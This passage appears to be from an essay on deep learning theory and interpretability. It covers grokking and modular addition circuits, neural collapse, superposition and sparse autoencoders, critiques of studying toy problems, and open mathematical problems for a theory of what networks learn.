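A positive margin requires the network to get every training example right, which is impossible with text. If "She opened the" comes before "door" in one document and "window" in another, no weights can give both words the largest logit. The network can at best match each next word's probability, and its loss can't fall below the remaining uncertainty about that word.

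A related principle does carry over. With a tiny weight decay and unlimited training time, a network should first minimize the loss and then find the smallest-norm weights that achieve that minimum. Simon and colleagues describe a case where a result of this kind matches networks trained on real classification tasks. Late in training, the last hidden layer's activations cluster by class, and the cluster centers are equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse, and theorists have derived it from the usual cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay.

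Neural collapse is probably the best evidence that optimality arguments can work outside algebra, but it concerns the last layer, where the problem is most symmetric. That layer can treat the classes as interchangeable labels, much as the addition network treats all wrong answers alike. The derivation of neural collapse doesn't explain how earlier layers distinguish cats from dogs.

Training of language models also stops well before any optimum, so a theory of these models has to describe how they change during training as well as the solution they would eventually reach. Their loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings.

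One idealization about the training path is less of a problem. Proofs often assume infinitely small steps, while real training uses a finite learning rate η. With full-batch gradient descent, the curvature of the loss typically rises until it is near 2/η (40 for a learning rate of 0.05) and then stays there. According to Simon and colleagues, recent work reproduces the training path of realistic networks by adding a penalty on curvature to the idealized equations. Because the theory can be corrected in this way, assuming infinitely small steps need not invalidate it.

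### One task, one circuit

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small transformers on a single algorithmic task that one circuit solves, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits on much harder tasks. They also note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on that task. Nanda has speculated that many circuits in a large model form suddenly but at different times, so their combined effect on the loss looks like a smooth curve. If so, researchers can't tell from the overall curve when any particular circuit forms.

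The margin theorem's argument for one frequency per neuron should still hold when two tasks use separate neurons, because the tasks then affect each other only through how the total weight is divided between them. But if they use the same neurons, a change that helps one task may harm the other, and the best shared neuron may not be the best for either.

Sharing neurons is harmless when the tasks need the same computation. For instance, the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are used for both plain sums and calendar questions. Sharing causes more trouble when the concepts are unrelated.

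### More features than neurons

Many interpretability researchers think that language models represent far more features than they have neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores features as directions that are nearly perpendicular. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighboring features are active with strength 1, measuring the activation along the first feature's direction gives 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from the second feature, which the network can tolerate if few features are active at once.

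Mathematicians have proved that a sparse list of m features, s of them active, can be compressed into roughly s·log(m/s) dimensions, up to a constant factor, and recovered exactly. For a million features with 50 active at a time, that is about 500 dimensions times the constant.

However, the recovery requires knowing the feature directions, which a trained network does not provide. Sparse autoencoders are designed to infer both the directions and the active features from activations alone. Classical theorems guarantee a unique answer if features are exactly sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Levine notes that real activations violate these assumptions because features occur together. In the extreme case, two features are always active together with equal strength, so the activations contain only their sum and no method could separate them using activations alone.

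Modular addition largely avoids this problem because its features aren't sparse. Every number has a position on the circle for every key frequency, so all five frequencies are active on every input and the network gains little by having them share neurons. This makes the circuit easier to interpret but less typical. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that guide interpretability research: features are directions, they have a definite location in the network, each is active on few inputs, and complex mechanisms are built from simpler ones. The modular addition circuit doesn't fit the third assumption, even though it is the best-understood circuit in the field.

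### Explanations that a theorem could contradict

Even a complete list of features would not settle what counts as the right description. Levine compares the addition table with a chatbot's refusals. In several chat models, one direction in the activations predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and changing the activations along that direction turns refusal on or off. This is good causal evidence, but there is no single right answer for when the model should refuse, so there is no exact target for a theory to derive. Simon and colleagues make the same point with photographs. Nobody can write a formula that separates cats from dogs by their pixels, so people train networks to do it.

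Interpretability researchers also have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, which makes it hard to say when one is wrong. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate this problem with a parody. They round a network's weights, count the primes, and show that the count tracks test performance during grokking. The relationship is real, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in other networks.

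We can calculate every activation and gradient in a network, so we already have an exact account of why it does anything, but that account teaches us almost nothing. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the network and still specific enough to be wrong. "The output phase is the sum of the two input phases" meets both requirements. Many explanations of language models amount to the claim that certain neurons are involved in a behavior, which is consistent with almost any set of trained weights. The dispute over cosets showed that even a fairly precise explanation can leave a lot of detail unspecified.

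### The case for and against solving toy problems

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that explaining grokking for its own sake is worth much effort. They call it an edge case, along with double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, two other puzzles about how networks learn. Grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. Yet 389 papers accepted at three major conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of the three.

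They want researchers to keep studying these subjects, but with more work on broad theories that a phenomenon can help to test, as distinct from narrow hypotheses made to fit a single phenomenon. They also see an advantage in simplified settings, which take few resources to study and suit both mathematics and experiments.

By this standard, the explanation of modular addition does fairly well. It correctly predicted the effect of changing the activation function, and it extends from addition to every finite group, neither of which the prime-counting parody could do. But it applies almost entirely within algebra. The theory that grokking is a move from fixed to learned features applies to more kinds of task, and Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves cite it as an example of grokking's wider value.

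They answer three objections. The first is that curiosity is reason enough, and they reply that most deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that the field already knows all this, and they reply that published papers often don't show it. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful, and they reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. That is true, but the estimate can be very noisy. For example, research on grokking also led to a more numerically stable softmax, which would have been hard to predict.

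Simon and colleagues defend a more ambitious program. They answer the criticism that theorists have tried for decades without success by arguing that today's networks offer far more to measure, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They answer the criticism that solvable models are too primitive compared with language models by arguing that partial theories already help. For example, theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. This is a good defense of theory in general but a weaker one of modular addition, because the scaling rules came from studying very wide networks, not from solving a toy task.

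Some critics would rather have a theory of data than a theory of deep learning, and Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both. They suspect that networks often learn from a small set of statistics of the data, but they list finding those statistics as an open problem. They also expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. Modular addition could well be one of these cases, so their program might succeed on large models without explaining the five frequencies.

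*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* calls itself a concrete example of this program, with exact predictions about what happens inside a network. This description is fair, although the predictions are for the idealized set-up.

### Gaps as mathematical problems

Levine turns these gaps into problems that a mathematician could solve. One is to find the probability that a network trained on a given group learns each possible set of representations, as a function of its width and weight decay. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives part of the answer for commutative groups. It shows that if the starting directions are uniformly random, each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the nontrivial representations, but this result assumes that the neurons learn independently.

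Another problem replaces the margin with the learning coefficient λ, a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on algebra. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights are almost optimal. Levine asks whether, among the exact solutions of modular addition near a Fourier solution, those with the smallest λ must also have one frequency per neuron. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine neurons. A proof would connect this single-frequency structure to a quantity that researchers can estimate for any network. However, the underlying theory is about Bayesian learning, and its link to gradient descent is an open problem.

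A third problem has no group structure. In a video game, an agent is trained to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the data equally well. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, places the coin at random in a small share of the training runs, and asks how likely the network is to learn the wrong rule. A theorem shows that the input encoding determines the answer for linear models, but the question is still open for a network with just two hidden neurons.

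AI models helped draft Levine's paper, and the problem list grew out of about 200 pages that one model wrote overnight and another checked. So the list shouldn't be read as a consensus on which problems matter most.

### Three possible reasons

The difficulty of going beyond modular addition has at least three possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
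|---|---|
| Natural tasks lack comparable structure | Equally good networks use different mechanisms, and no short description fits any of them well |
| The structure exists, but in an unknown basis | Networks trained separately agree on something, and a change of coordinates makes it simple |
| The theory is immature | Derivations fail even when researchers know both the structure and the basis |

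The third explanation is at least partly true, because it applies to modular addition itself. Researchers know the right basis for the five-frequency transformer, but nobody can derive the number of frequencies or predict which ones it will use. The coin problem is similar, since both candidate rules are known and can be stated in a sentence.

The second has a precedent in modular multiplication, where the ordinary Fourier spectrum looks flat until researchers reorder the numbers. There is also suggestive evidence from large models. Simon and colleagues report that networks develop more similar representations as they get larger and better, even when their architectures differ or when one is trained on images and another on text. But they add that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Even real agreement would show only that the networks found the same thing, not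 that it has a simple description.

Evidence for the first explanation is harder to get, because failing to find structure doesn't show that it is absent. For example, the attention patterns in Wen and colleagues' bracket networks seemed to have little in common, but how closely a network met the balance condition still helped predict its accuracy.

Two experiments would help to separate the first two explanations. The first is a blind test in which researchers disguise algebraic tasks by renaming the inputs and answers, then check whether a method finds the right basis without being told the task. If a method passed this test on many tasks but found nothing in natural data, its failure would be evidence that the structure isn't there.

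The other experiment would add systematic exceptions to the addition table, like irregular verbs in a language. Swaroop's networks learned most of the algorithm with 30% of their labels wrong, but those errors were random. Systematic exceptions would give the network something else to learn. If the theory became less accurate only gradually as exceptions were added, approximate structure might be enough for a theory of natural tasks. If it failed after a few exceptions, its success would depend mostly on the table having none.

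Neither experiment can replace progress on the third explanation. Until theorists can predict which frequencies a small transformer will learn on a task they understand completely, their failure to predict what a language model learns is weak evidence that language lacks the right structure.
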